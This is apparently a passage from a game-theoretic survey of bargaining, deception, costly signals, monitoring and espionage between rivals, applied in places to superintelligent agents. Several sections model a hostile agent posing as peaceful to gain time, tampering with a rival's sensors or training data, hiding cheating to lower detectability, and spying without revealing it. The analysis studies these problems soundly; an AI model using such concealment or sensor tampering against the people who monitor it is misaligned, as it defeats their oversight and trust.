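Suppose A is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong A beats an unprepared B with probability 0.9 and a prepared one with probability 0.7. For a weak A the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. Fighting costs each side 0.05, and preparation costs B another 0.125. The following is then an equilibrium:

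- A weak A demands 0.5. A strong A demands 0.875 two-thirds of the time, but demands only 0.5 the rest of the time.
- B rejects the demand for 0.5 half the time and fights unprepared. It rejects the demand for 0.875 eight times in nine and prepares before fighting.

If a strong A makes the larger demand, it reveals its strength. It then has an 8/9 chance of fighting a prepared B, which is worth 0.65, and a 1/9 chance of getting 0.875, so its expected payoff is 8/9 × 0.65 + 1/9 × 0.875 = 0.675. If it makes the smaller demand, it settles for 0.5 half the time and otherwise fights an unprepared B, which is worth 0.85. The average is again 0.675, so it is willing to make either demand. A strong A would rather fight than get 0.5, so it feigns weakness only because B might reject the offer. A weak A has no reason to make the larger demand, since that would probably lead to a war it expects to lose.

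Because agents can feint in this way, an agent's restraint doesn't clearly show whether it is strong or weak. In simpler models, an agent that could have demonstrated its strength but didn't is probably weak, and the American government reasoned this way about China. In this model, a quarter of the agents that demand 0.5 are strong.

Slantchev also finds that a strong agent feigns weakness less often when surprise would help it more. If a strong A beats an unprepared B with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9, the chance that A feigns weakness falls from one-third to one-fifth. B has more to lose from being unprepared, so it prepares even when it thinks A is probably weak. A then has to demand less to catch B unprepared.

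He also studied a version in which both sides choose how hard to fight. A strong agent still does better in a war if its rival thinks it is weak, because the rival makes less effort. But in the equilibria he found, B always accepts the modest demand, so feigning weakness never leads to a surprise attack. He suspects this result comes from the formula he used to turn effort into a chance of victory. Either way, the prediction that a strong agent will lure its rival into war depends on how the model represents fighting.

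The evidence from Korea is also open to dispute. Some scholars think that China's threats were credible and the Americans misjudged them, while others think that China wanted the war. Slantchev rejects both explanations, but his model was designed partly to explain Korea, so it needs evidence from other cases.

### Hiding goals

Fearon mentions only briefly that states may hide their willingness to fight so that they don't look like aggressors. This motive could matter more for a superintelligent agent, whose rivals may know very little about what it wants.

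Suppose A will soon be much stronger than B. A may be peaceful, or it may be hostile and attack later. Waiting is worth 0.5 to B if A is peaceful but only 0.1 if A is hostile, while attacking now is worth 0.4. If the probability that A is hostile is h, waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.4h on average, so B should attack now if h is greater than one quarter.

If B would attack A on learning that A is hostile, a hostile A has a reason to claim that it is peaceful. A peaceful A will make the same claim, so B learns nothing from it. If h is 0.2, B keeps the peace, and a hostile A gets the time it needs. If h is 0.3, B attacks even though A is probably peaceful, and a peaceful A can't prevent the attack by telling the truth.

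But agents don't always benefit from hiding what they want. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* examines uncertainty about preferred policies, whereas most studies of bargaining and war focus on uncertainty about strength and costs. In this setting, war may be unavoidable without communication, but cheap talk can bring peace and efficient agreements. For example, if B needs copper and A offers it iron, B gains by correcting the mistake. This gives agents a reason to be honest about which terms they would like, but B still can't tell whether A intends to keep an agreement.

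### Lies that work on naive listeners

Outright lies about plans sometimes work even between enemies. In 1944 the Allies feinted at Calais before landing in Normandy. The success of such a lie is hard to explain if everyone is fully rational. The attacker's gain was the defender's loss, so the Germans should have ignored any sign of an attack on Calais that the Allies could fake with almost no effort.

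*Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* represents the decision as a game. The Allies get 2 if they attack Calais while the Germans defend Normandy, 1 if they attack Normandy while the Germans defend Calais, and −1 if they attack the place the Germans are defending. The Germans' payoffs are the reverse. Calais is worth more because it is closer to England, although the game exaggerates the difference to make it clearer.

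If both sides are fully rational, the Germans defend Calais with probability 0.6 and the Allies attack it with probability 0.4. The Allies' expected payoff is 0.2, and nothing they announce can improve it.

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) explains successful lies by allowing for players who don't reason fully about their opponents. In a simplified version, a German commander is naive with probability v and believes whatever the Allies announce. Otherwise he is fully rational and knows that they may be lying. If the Allies announce an attack on Normandy and attack Calais instead, they get 2 against a naive commander and −1 against a rational one, or 3v − 1 on average. This is more than the 0.2 they would average without lying if v is greater than 0.4. If v is smaller, rational commanders can defend Calais often enough to make up for the naive ones, and lying gives the Allies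 no advantage.

This fits Crawford's finding that in some cases rational players exploit less rational ones without falling for the lies themselves. In the simplified game, the Allies do better with a false threat to Normandy, but the real Allies threatened Calais. One possible reason is that a threat to Calais doesn't need to be very convincing. With these payoffs, the Germans should defend Calais if they think an attack there is more than 40 percent likely, but Normandy only if they think an attack there is more than 60 percent likely.

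A superintelligent agent is unlikely to believe everything a rival tells it, but it might not follow the rival's reasoning far enough, particularly if the rival is more capable. It would then be naive in the relevant sense, even if no human could fool it.

### How far can deception go?

A Bayesian listener, which revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, has some protection against lies. Suppose B initially thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong A always claims to be strong, and a weak A makes the same claim 60 percent of the time. B knows these frequencies but not A's type.

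B hears the claim 80 percent of the time. When it does, the probability that A is strong is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The other 20 percent of the time, A admits it is weak, and the probability falls to zero. B's average estimate after hearing from A is therefore 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, the same as before. The average would stay at 0.5 however often A lied, as long as B knew how often each type of A would send each message.

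A can still mislead B on a particular occasion. If a weak A bluffs, B's estimate that it is strong rises from 0.5 to 0.625. A strong A that tells the truth gets the same estimate, but B would be certain of its strength if weak agents never bluffed. On average, B's overestimates of weak agents and underestimates of strong ones cancel out. Lying harms a listener like B mainly by making it stop believing true messages. Russia's warnings in 1914 may have failed for this reason.

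This protection depends on B having a correct model of the messages and other evidence it receives. Information warfare can attack the message, the sensors B uses to observe its rival, or the model B uses to interpret what it observes.

Attacks through messages include lies, bluffs, selective truths and misleading behaviour such as a deliberately modest demand. B sees or hears exactly what A intended, and may draw the wrong conclusion from it. If B knows how often each type of A would behave this way, it can take this into account, though it may have to disregard honest messages as well.

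A might make B's observations inaccurate by hiding equipment from B's sensors, forging records or altering what the sensors report. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A has a secret weapon, and checks with a sensor that misses a real weapon 10 percent of the time and never gives a false alarm. After three independent readings that find nothing, B should think the probability of a weapon is only about 0.1 percent. But if A has a weapon and controls the sensor, every reading will find nothing, and each will make B more confident that A has no weapon.

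B can protect itself by allowing for tampering. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an A with a weapon would control the sensor, then no number of negative readings should lower its estimated probability of a weapon below about 4.8 percent. This makes B harder to fool, but an honest A with no weapon can no longer use the sensor to remove all of B's suspicion.

Attacks on the model exploit B's assumptions about the world. A might corrupt the data B learns from, choose a plan B has never considered, or behave well for years so that B learns to expect it. The American government misjudged China partly because Chinese troops hid from reconnaissance aircraft, but also because it assumed that preparations for a major war would be visible. Better aircraft cameras might have found the troops without correcting that assumption.

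An agent that assigns zero probability to a possibility can't learn that it is true by applying the rules of probability, however much evidence it collects. Greater intelligence would help B consider more possibilities, but it would also help A look for ones B had missed. B could reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but it would have trouble deciding which observations should make that more likely.

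## What does poor observation do to cooperation in repeated dealings?

In most of the examples so far, A and B deal with each other only once. If they expect to keep doing so, each can base its future conduct on what the other does now, so an agent that gains by cheating today may lose more later. This could keep both agents to a deal even if no court enforces it and neither can prove its intentions. But it depends on each agent noticing when the other cheats.

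The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, A and B each decide whether to keep an agreement or cheat. If both keep it, each gets 2. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both cheat (mutual defection), each gets 1. If they play only one round, each agent gets more by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 instead of 2.

When the game repeats, the result depends on how much the agents care about the future. This is measured by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, where a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now. δ can also represent the chance that there will be a next round. The average values below weight each round in this way, so an agent that gets 2 in every round has an average value of 2.

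Suppose A and B see each other's actions perfectly and cooperate until one cheats, after which both defect forever. An agent that cheats gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, a discounted average of 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ. This is no more than the 2 it would get by cooperating if δ is at least 0.5. The threat is credible because an agent that expects the other to defect forever can do no better than defect itself.

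The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved a strong version. If two players are patient enough, an equilibrium with credible threats can produce any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it. In this game, that lowest payoff is 1. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment.

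The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, not that it will happen. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium. If the agents are patient enough, there is also a lopsided equilibrium where A cheats in every fourth round and B puts up with it. A then averages about 2.25 per round and B about 1.5, so the agents still have to bargain over which equilibrium to play.

### A shared alarm

Now suppose that neither agent can see what the other did. Instead both hear the same alarm, which sounds with probability q if one of them has cheated in that round, and by mistake with probability e if both have cooperated. They cooperate until the first alarm, then defect for good. (The payoffs are now averages over chance events, because an agent that received exactly 0 would know that the other had cheated.)

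Let W be the average amount by which this arrangement beats mutual defection. Cooperation yields 1 more than defection in the current round, and continues into the next with probability 1 − e, so

W = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − e)W, which gives W = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δe).

An agent that cheats once gains an extra 1 in the current round, but lowers the chance that cooperation continues from 1 − e to 1 − q. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

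δ(q − e)W ≥ 1 − δ.

Substituting for W and rearranging gives

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2e).

With perfect observation, q is 1 and e is 0, so the required discount factor is still 0.5. If the alarm catches 60 percent of cheating (q = 0.6) and sounds falsely in 10 percent of honest rounds (e = 0.1), the agents need a discount factor of at least 0.71. If q is no more than 2e, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. This is true of an alarm with q = 0.2 and e = 0.1, even though it is twice as likely to sound after cheating as after honest play. A cheater has little future cooperation to lose, because a false alarm would probably have ended it soon anyway.

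False alarms lower the agents' payoffs even when nobody cheats. With δ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the average value to each agent, 1 + W, is about 1.53 instead of 2, so the agents lose nearly half of the possible gain from cooperation. The loss is larger when the agents are more patient. At δ = 0.99 the value falls to about 1.09, because most of the future the agents care about comes after the first false alarm.

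### Hiding evidence and planting it

An agent that hides its cheating lowers q. If A's concealment reduces q from 0.6 to 0.2 and B knows this, the arrangement collapses and A loses its share of the gains too. A might therefore prefer to be unable to hide anything, if B could confirm it. B might also try to raise q by inspecting A more closely.

Concealment benefits A if B doesn't know about it. Suppose B still believes q is 0.6 when it is really 0.2, and A cheats in every round until the alarm sounds. With δ = 0.9, A gets about 1.71, compared with 1.53 for cooperating honestly. B gets about 0.64, less than the 1 it would have gotten by refusing to cooperate at all.

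A third party, C, may gain if A and B stop cooperating. Suppose C can set off the alarm in three rounds out of ten, whatever A and B have done. This raises e from 0.1 to 0.37, but q only from 0.6 to 0.72, because many of the forged alarms coincide with real ones. Now q is less than 2e, and no discount factor can sustain cooperation. Knowing exactly how often C forges an alarm doesn't help A and B, because they can't tell which alarms are forged.

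### What milder punishments recover

Ending cooperation permanently after one ambiguous sign of cheating is harsher than necessary. *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1982) models a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output but observe only the market price. A low price could mean that a firm has cheated or that demand is weak. When the price falls low enough, the firms start a price war of fixed length and then resume cooperating. In equilibrium no firm cheats, but price wars still happen whenever demand falls far enough.

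In the alarm example with δ = 0.9, four rounds of mutual defection after each alarm are enough to deter cheating, and they raise the average value from 1.53 to about 1.76. The agents could do slightly better with a shared lottery that ends cooperation for good after about 28 percent of alarms. The lecture notes of the MIT economist Alexander Wolitzky cover this kind of rule. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, finds the best result that the two can reach if they always act alike, which in the alarm example is

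2 − e/(q − e), or 1.8.

The remaining loss comes from the alarm's inaccuracy. Cheating gains an agent 1 and raises the chance of an alarm by q − e, or 0.5, so each alarm must reduce each agent's payoff by 2 to make cheating unprofitable. Honest agents face a false alarm in one round out of ten, so they lose 0.2 per round on average. Once δ reaches 0.71, extra patience doesn't reduce this loss. When q is at most 2e, cooperation still fails under milder punishments.

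A fine paid by one agent to the other would waste nothing, but the agents can't tell from the shared alarm which of them cheated. If A had to pay B after every alarm, A would have less reason to cheat, but B would have more.

Separate alarms for A and B solve this. Suppose each agent's alarm sounds with probability 0.6 if that agent cheats and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the agent pays the other agent 2 whenever its alarm sounds. Honest agents pay 0.2 per round on average and receive the same amount, so each keeps the full value of 2. Cheating raises an agent's expected fine by 1, which cancels its gain, and a slightly larger fine would make cheating a loss. If an agent refuses to pay, cooperation ends. At δ = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 9 to each agent, so both would rather pay the fine of 2.

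Separate alarms can support cooperation even if concealment has reduced q to 0.2, but the fine must then be 10 and δ at least about 0.91. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) generalised the idea. Its central condition is that the agents can sometimes act so that no cheating by one would produce the same pattern of signals as cheating by another. If this holds, sufficiently patient agents can come close to full cooperation despite the noise.

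The theorem takes the signal probabilities as given, which is a strong assumption for agents that can forge evidence. With fines, B collects 2 every time A's alarm sounds, so B has a reason to set it off. Neither agent has this reason to set off the shared alarm, because both suffer when it sounds.

### When each side has its own evidence

Monitoring is public when everyone sees the same signals, as with the shared alarm. Two rivals with their own sensors are more likely to have private monitoring, where each gets its own evidence and doesn't know what the other has seen. Private monitoring can prevent cooperation even if the sensors are almost always accurate.

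Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 8*, explains the problem using a game with two rounds. The first is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, players A and B each choose a good option or a bad one. They get 3 each if both choose good, 1 each if both choose bad, and nothing if their choices differ. If they could observe each other perfectly, they could cooperate in the first round by planning to choose the good option in the second only if nobody had cheated.

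Now suppose each agent has a private sensor that is wrong one time in a million, and the errors are independent. B's sensor reports that A cheated. In the equilibrium they are trying to sustain, A never cheats, so B concludes that the sensor made a mistake. A doesn't know this and will almost certainly choose the good option, so B does best to choose it too. But if B ignores the sensor, A can cheat without consequences.

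Wolitzky proves that if the agents' observation errors are independent, however rare, the agents never cooperate in the first round of any equilibrium in which each strictly prefers its own plan. Cooperation is possible if the sensors usually make the same mistakes at the same time, because an agent that gets a bad reading then expects the other to have had one too, and to switch to the bad option.

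In longer games, the agents have several ways around this problem. They could announce what they have seen, provided that the arrangement gives them no reason to lie. They could act with some randomness, so that a bad reading is evidence of what the other agent did. Or each could keep the other indifferent between cooperating and cheating no matter what has happened, which makes the other's beliefs irrelevant.

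With perfect sensors and δ = 0.9, a cooperating agent that sees the other cheat starts defecting with probability 1/9, and a defecting agent that sees the other cooperate returns to cooperating with the same probability. Cheating a cooperator gains an agent 1, but it also creates a 1/9 chance of facing a defector from then on and losing future cooperation worth 9. The expected loss is therefore also 1, so the agent is indifferent between cheating and cooperating. If the sensors sometimes make mistakes, small adjustments to these probabilities keep the agents indifferent. With independent errors in one reading out of a hundred, both can still average about 1.99. But in this game the method needs q − e to be greater than 0.5, so it fails with a private sensor as unreliable as the alarm, where the difference is exactly 0.5.

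In 2002, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki used strategies of this sort to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with accurate but private monitoring. According to *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, this method can't produce a folk theorem in most other games, even when the noise becomes vanishingly small. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved a much broader folk theorem that covers almost all two-player games in which each player's sensor can give enough different readings. His result doesn't require the players to communicate or share a lottery.

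These theorems prove that equilibria exist, but it is less clear that agents would play them. An agent that is indifferent between cheating and cooperating has no reason to choose the exact probabilities that keep its rival indifferent. As Wolitzky points out, even a slight preference for one action would determine its choice. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, found that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, so small changes in how potential opponents behave can undermine them. Two superintelligences could easily compute the right probabilities, but each would also need to expect the other to use them.

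### Would faster agents cooperate more easily?

Very fast agents could divide the same year into many more rounds. This brings δ for each round closer to 1, which seems to help, but a shorter round also provides less evidence of cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit on how large a gain from cheating the agents can deter, whether monitoring is public or private:

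gain from cheating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

Here detectability measures how much cheating changes the probabilities of the signals. For the alarm it equals (q − e)²/(e(1 − e)), which is about 2.8 when q is 0.6 and e is 0.1. If concealment reduces q to 0.2, detectability falls to about 0.11. To offset this, δ/(1 − δ) would have to be 25 times as large, which means raising δ from 0.9 to about 0.996.

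If the agents shorten their rounds and detectability falls in proportion to 1 − δ, the loss of detectability cancels the gain from greater patience between rounds. The agents can then typically cooperate partially but not fully. Shorter rounds therefore help only if the agents also gather evidence faster.

### When the attacker is hard to identify

With more than two agents, a victim may know that it was attacked but not by whom. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) studied this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, one of several potential attackers may get an opportunity to strike. The defender sees an imperfect signal of whether there was an attack and who was responsible, then decides whether to retaliate. The defender gains by hitting the guilty attacker but loses by hitting an innocent one.

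The defender can miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker, or see an attack that never happened. While the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage. In 1998 the United States attributed intrusions into its military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian hacking attempt, which turned out to be a test that the party's Michigan branch had paid for.

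When a defender can't be sure who attacked it, each attacker's behavior affects the others'. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less. The others then have less retaliation to fear, so they attack more often too. An attacker can also frame someone else. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

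Attackers in the model prefer to imitate rivals that are already aggressive, or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against such rivals is more convincing. If an agent tries to earn trust by making its own attacks easy to recognise, this reduces its own incentive to attack but also makes it a better target for imitation.

Better evidence can also weaken deterrence. In one example, an attacker gains 1/3 from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates. The defender sees suspicious activity three quarters of the time after an attack and a quarter of the time when there was no attack. It is willing to retaliate only if it is at least 50 percent sure that an attack occurred. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time.

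The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that proves the attacker's guilt, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. Suspicious activity without the code becomes weaker evidence of an attack, because a real attack might have contained it. If the attacker still attacked a quarter of the time, the defender would no longer be sure enough to retaliate without finding the code. The code turns up too rarely for that threat alone to deter the attacker, so attacks become more frequent. Once the attacker attacks a third of the time, the defender is again willing to retaliate after suspicious activity without the code.

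In another example, a defender faces two attackers and must be 75 percent sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first it misses a third of the first attacker's attacks. Better sensors detect all of them, but the newly detected ones look like the second attacker's work. Evidence pointing to the second attacker is now too unreliable for the defender to act on, so the second attacker strikes at every opportunity. Some of these extra attacks look like the first attacker's work, so the defender also loses confidence in evidence pointing to the first attacker. It then never retaliates, and both attackers always attack.

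Baliga and colleagues identify several improvements that always help the defender, including fewer false alarms and better detection of attacks whose source is clear. The defender also does better if it can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation. All the attackers then attack less often, so a larger share of ambiguous signals are false alarms, and the best policy may retaliate less after them. The policy should concentrate on the attackers that respond most to threats, which may not be the most aggressive.

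The model has only two stages and assumes that the defender gains something by punishing the guilty, perhaps because this discourages later attacks. It doesn't show how a defender and its rivals would build cooperation over time, but it suggests that A and B could fail to cooperate because of agents outside their deal.

### Betrayals that end the game

All these models of repeated cooperation rely on the victim being able to punish the cheat later. They assume that the same players keep playing with the same payoffs and options. This is reasonable for firms in a cartel, but one superintelligent agent might be able to destroy or disarm another in a single move.

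Suppose that A and B observe each other perfectly, but cheating also destroys the victim with probability k. The survivor then takes everything that the two would have produced together, or 4 per round. If the victim survives, it stays on its guard and both get 1 per round from then on. Cheating is worth 3(1 − δ) + δ(1 + 3k), and cooperating is better only if

δ ≥ 1/(2 − 3k).

If k is 0.1, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.59. Once k reaches one third, no discount factor is high enough. Patience no longer helps sustain cooperation, because a patient agent also highly values the resources it would control after its rival was gone. Better monitoring after the fact doesn't help if the victim has already been eliminated.

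Other agents might punish A on B's behalf. Wolitzky describes models where members of a population meet at random and never learn each other's identities. Anyone who meets a cheat starts defecting against everyone, and the defection spreads until the original cheat suffers too. This threat can deter cheating if all the members are patient enough and the population isn't too large. But if A destroys B, B can't pass the punishment on. Outsiders would have to notice the attack, identify A as the attacker and still be strong enough to punish A after it had taken B's resources.

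The danger can also undermine cooperation long before any attack is possible. Suppose both agents know that A will be able to destroy B in the hundredth round, and that cooperation will end then whatever they do. Neither has any future cooperation to lose by cheating in the ninety-ninth round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninety-eighth, and so on back to the first. Keeping the early stakes small makes early betrayals less harmful, but doesn't by itself change this reasoning.

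Private information can stop cooperation from unravelling. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in a long game with a known end, a slight doubt about the other player's payoffs can support nearly any outcome that an endless game could. For example, B might think there is a small chance that A prefers to keep its agreements. A hostile A then has a reason to act like an honest one for most of the game, so B would learn little from ninety rounds of good behaviour about what A will do in the hundredth.

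## How can an agent gather reliable information about a rival?

B can learn only so much about A from ninety rounds of good behaviour. To learn more, B needs to see A do something that a different type of A couldn't do or would lose too much by doing.

### Costly signals

Suppose A gains 0.2 if B thinks it is strong, because B then concedes more. A can try to prove its strength by quickly building a large fleet, which costs a strong A 0.1 and a weak A 0.25. A strong A ends up 0.1 ahead and a weak A 0.05 behind, so only a strong A builds the fleet, and B can safely believe what it sees. The signal works as long as

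cost to a strong A < value of being thought strong < cost to a weak A.

The strong A still spends half of what it gains. It could build a slightly smaller fleet, but a weak A would build one too if it could do so for less than 0.2. The more A gains from being thought strong, the more it has to spend to prove its strength. If being thought strong is worth 0.3, a weak A would also build the original fleet, so the fleet would no longer show that A is strong.

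A weak deceiver can respond by making the display cheaper. If it learns to build a convincing imitation fleet for 0.15, both types will have fleets and B can't tell them apart. B therefore needs to know roughly what the display would cost each type of A, which is difficult if A has technology that B has never seen.

A signal can also work if both types give up the same amount to send it but value the result differently. Suppose B may seize a region that A holds. A values the region at either 0.4 or 0.1, and only A knows which. A fight lowers A's payoff by 0.1 and gives it an even chance of keeping the region, so fighting is worth 0.1 to A if it values the region at 0.4, and −0.05 if it values the region at 0.1. B will certainly attack if it expects A to give up the region, but only one time in five if it expects A to fight.

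If A values the region highly, its payoff averages 0.34 when B believes it will fight and 0.1 when B doesn't. If A values the region little, its payoff averages 0.08 when B believes it will fight, because A then keeps the region four times out of five, and 0 when B doesn't. A could therefore send a believable signal by spending 0.1 on a useless monument, because only an A that would really fight gains more than 0.1 from being believed.

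*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) calls this sinking costs and contrasts it with tying hands, where an agent arranges to suffer a penalty later if it doesn't carry out its threat. In Fearon's account, domestic audiences impose the penalty by punishing a leader who backs down. Schelling had proposed tied hands in the 1950s, when the United States was looking for ways to make its promises to defend distant interests believable (Reiter, 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

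In the example, A might deposit 0.06 with a third party and forfeit it if it gives up the region without a fight. An A that values the region highly would fight anyway, so it never forfeits the deposit and keeps 0.34, compared with 0.24 after building the monument. But an A that values the region little would also make the deposit. Once it has, it would rather fight and lose 0.05 than yield and lose 0.06, and it averages 0.07 because B usually doesn't attack. The deposit therefore shows B that A will fight, but not how much A values the region. It also leads to more fighting, since both types of A now resist an attack. This matches Fearon's models, in which leaders never bluff with either kind of signal and do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

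*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) adds costs that the sender bears in instalments and costs that it can later reduce. For superintelligent agents, the harder question is who would enforce a penalty. An agent without voters to punish it needs a third party to hold a deposit that it can forfeit, and its rival has to make sure that the third party isn't secretly working for the agent.

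The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished signals, whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, from indices, which observers trust because they seem inseparable from what they indicate. A threat is a signal, while the heat from a large computing cluster is closer to an index because the cluster has to release it somewhere. Indices reveal capabilities more easily than intentions, and they are reliable only until a deceiver learns which ones its rival is watching. Chinese troops in Korea, for example, had learned that they were being watched from the air and hid from aircraft.

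### Learning from refusals

Either agent can also learn about the other by making offers and seeing which ones it refuses. Economists call this screening. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a fight over a prize worth 1, and fighting costs A 0.05 and costs B either 0.05 or 0.2 with equal probability. Fighting is then worth 0.45 to a low-cost B and 0.3 to a high-cost B. A could offer B 0.45, which both types would accept, and keep 0.55, but it would prefer to give a high-cost B less.

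A might offer 0.42 first and raise the offer to 0.45 if B refuses. If refusing is safe, a high-cost B will wait for the better offer. But if each refusal carries a 20 percent risk that the crisis gets out of control and leads to war, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.42 to a high-cost B, so it may as well accept the first offer. A low-cost B loses nothing by refusing, since fighting and the second offer are both worth 0.45 to it. A therefore learns B's cost from its answer, but the overall chance of war is 10 percent.

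Fearon argued that rivals may be unable to clarify their power or resolve without a real risk of war, and here that risk makes B's answer informative. A averages 0.555 with the two offers, slightly more than the 0.55 from the safe offer. It could get 0.575 with an ultimatum, offering 0.3 once and fighting if B refuses, but they would then fight half the time. A would choose the ultimatum, as Fey and Kenkel's result implies.

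A high-cost B has a good reason to refuse the first offer if the two will bargain again. Suppose an identical dispute will follow. If B accepts the first offer, A will know that B's cost is high and will offer only 0.3 next time instead of 0.45. To make up for this loss of 0.15, A would have to offer 0.57 in the first dispute. But a low-cost B would also accept 0.57, then refuse the low offer in the second dispute and fight, so acceptance would no longer reveal anything about B's cost. The longer two agents expect to deal with each other, the more each has to gain from seeming stubborn at the start.

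### Limited trials of force

When a rival's strength is hidden, a small fight can reveal more about it than an offer. Suppose A is strong and thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. In both wars and skirmishes, A beats a weak rival with probability 0.8 and a strong one with probability 0.5. If they fight ten separate skirmishes and A wins five, the probability that B is strong rises to about 90 percent. If A wins eight, it falls to about 13 percent. If each skirmish does 0.001 of damage to each side and a full war does 0.1, ten skirmishes do a tenth as much damage as a war.

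Skirmishes provide reliable information only if both sides fight as they would in a war. A strong B that plans a surprise attack can lose some skirmishes on purpose, much as Slantchev's strong agents make modest demands. A weak B can put all its reserves into the skirmishes and look stronger than it would in a long war. Neither side is likely to use a secret weapon in a skirmish if revealing it would make it less effective. Skirmishes can also grow into larger fights.

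A participant in the 2017 discussion suggested that two AIs could fight over 1 percent of the universe, or simulate a war, and commit in advance to accepting the result. A simulation destroys nothing, but it needs accurate descriptions of both sides' forces, whereas a real fight at least tests weapons that exist. Each side would like to overstate its own forces and may be reluctant to describe a weapon that depends on secrecy.

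The agents must bind themselves in advance to accept the trial's result. If two strong agents are evenly matched, A will still win at least eight of the ten skirmishes by luck about 5 percent of the time. Suppose they had agreed, without binding themselves, that such a result would give A 0.8 of the prize. B knows that it is strong and that a full war is worth at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to it, so it would rather fight than accept 0.2. Without a binding commitment, a trial settles a dispute only if it changes the loser's mind about who would win a war.

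### Spying

Unlike the methods above, espionage doesn't require the rival to take part, which makes it attractive to an agent that distrusts what its rival chooses to show. *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) studies games where one player can buy imperfect information about what the other plans to do.

Suppose B holds a region that A might enter, and B's defences run on a program that B must write in advance. The program either yields to an intruder or fights it. If A stays out, A gets 0 and B gets 2. If A enters and B yields, each gets 1. If A enters and B fights, A loses 1 and B gets 0. Without espionage, A doesn't believe B will fight, because B does better by yielding once A has entered. So A enters and B yields.

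Now suppose A can pay 0.1 for a spy's report on B's program, which is right 90 percent of the time. The old equilibrium still exists, but there is also one in which B writes a fighting program one time in five, because A may now see it and stay out. A buys the report about 59 percent of the time and enters unless it shows a fighting program. The rest of the time, A enters without buying the report. In this equilibrium, A's average payoff falls from 1 to 0.6 while B's rises from 1 to about 1.06, so A would have been better off if B had known that A couldn't spy.

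Wang's *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) explains that espionage has two opposing effects in Solan and Yariv's work. The spy learns its target's plan, but a target that knows about the spying can gain the advantage of moving first by committing to a plan. In games like the example, which economists call chain-store games, Solan and Yariv found that players use espionage exactly when the outcome would be different if the target could openly commit first. An earlier version, *Games with Espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 1998), found that when spying is cheap enough, some targets in these games yield and others fight.

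They also found that in almost all games with two options per player, the price of information determines whether the spy buys it, but not how much it buys. In the example, raising the price to 0.2 leads B to fight 30 percent of the time instead of 20, but doesn't change how often A looks. The spy also acts as if its information were certain. At the original price, A stays out whenever the report shows a fighting program, although there is a 31 percent chance that B's program would yield.

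In this example, A sees the program that B will actually run. If B could easily show the spy a different one, it would always show a program that fights, and the spy's report would be no more informative than cheap talk. How much a spy can learn depends on how hard it is for the target to falsify its behaviour.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, put a number on this. In each round the target sees which of two equally likely situations it is in, then acts in a way that does or doesn't fit. Acting against its own needs costs it c. The spy sees the act and chooses a response anywhere between the two situations, and the target wants that response to be as far as possible from the truth. If the act fits the situation with probability μ, the spy's best response is to lean towards what it saw by exactly μ. The target then loses μ² if its act fits and (1 − μ)² + c if it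 doesn't. For it to be willing to do either, these must be equal, which gives

μ = (1 + c)/2.

When the cost of falsifying, c, is zero, the target's behaviour is uninformative. At c = 0.2, the target is honest 60 percent of the time, so even a spy that sees everything learns little. When c is 1 or more, the target is always honest.

This applies to a target that is certain someone is watching. If the target thinks the probability of being watched is no higher than c, it always behaves honestly, so a spy benefits from seeming not to exist. Bils and colleagues found that a listening spy waits before using what it knows. It may do nothing unusual in most rounds, which lowers the target's suspicion and makes the target's behaviour more honest. The tennis player Andre Agassi said he could read an opponent's serve but saved this for points that could turn the match.

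Britain had the same difficulty after it broke the German Enigma cipher, since acting on every decrypted message would have given the secret away. In Wang's model, a target ends all contact when it estimates that its rival guesses its moves correctly more often than some threshold. If the threshold is one fifth, a patient enough spy that knows every move will eventually make four deliberately wrong guesses for every correct one. But Wang's target doesn't look for patterns, and he admits that a real one might notice a pattern of four failures followed by a success.

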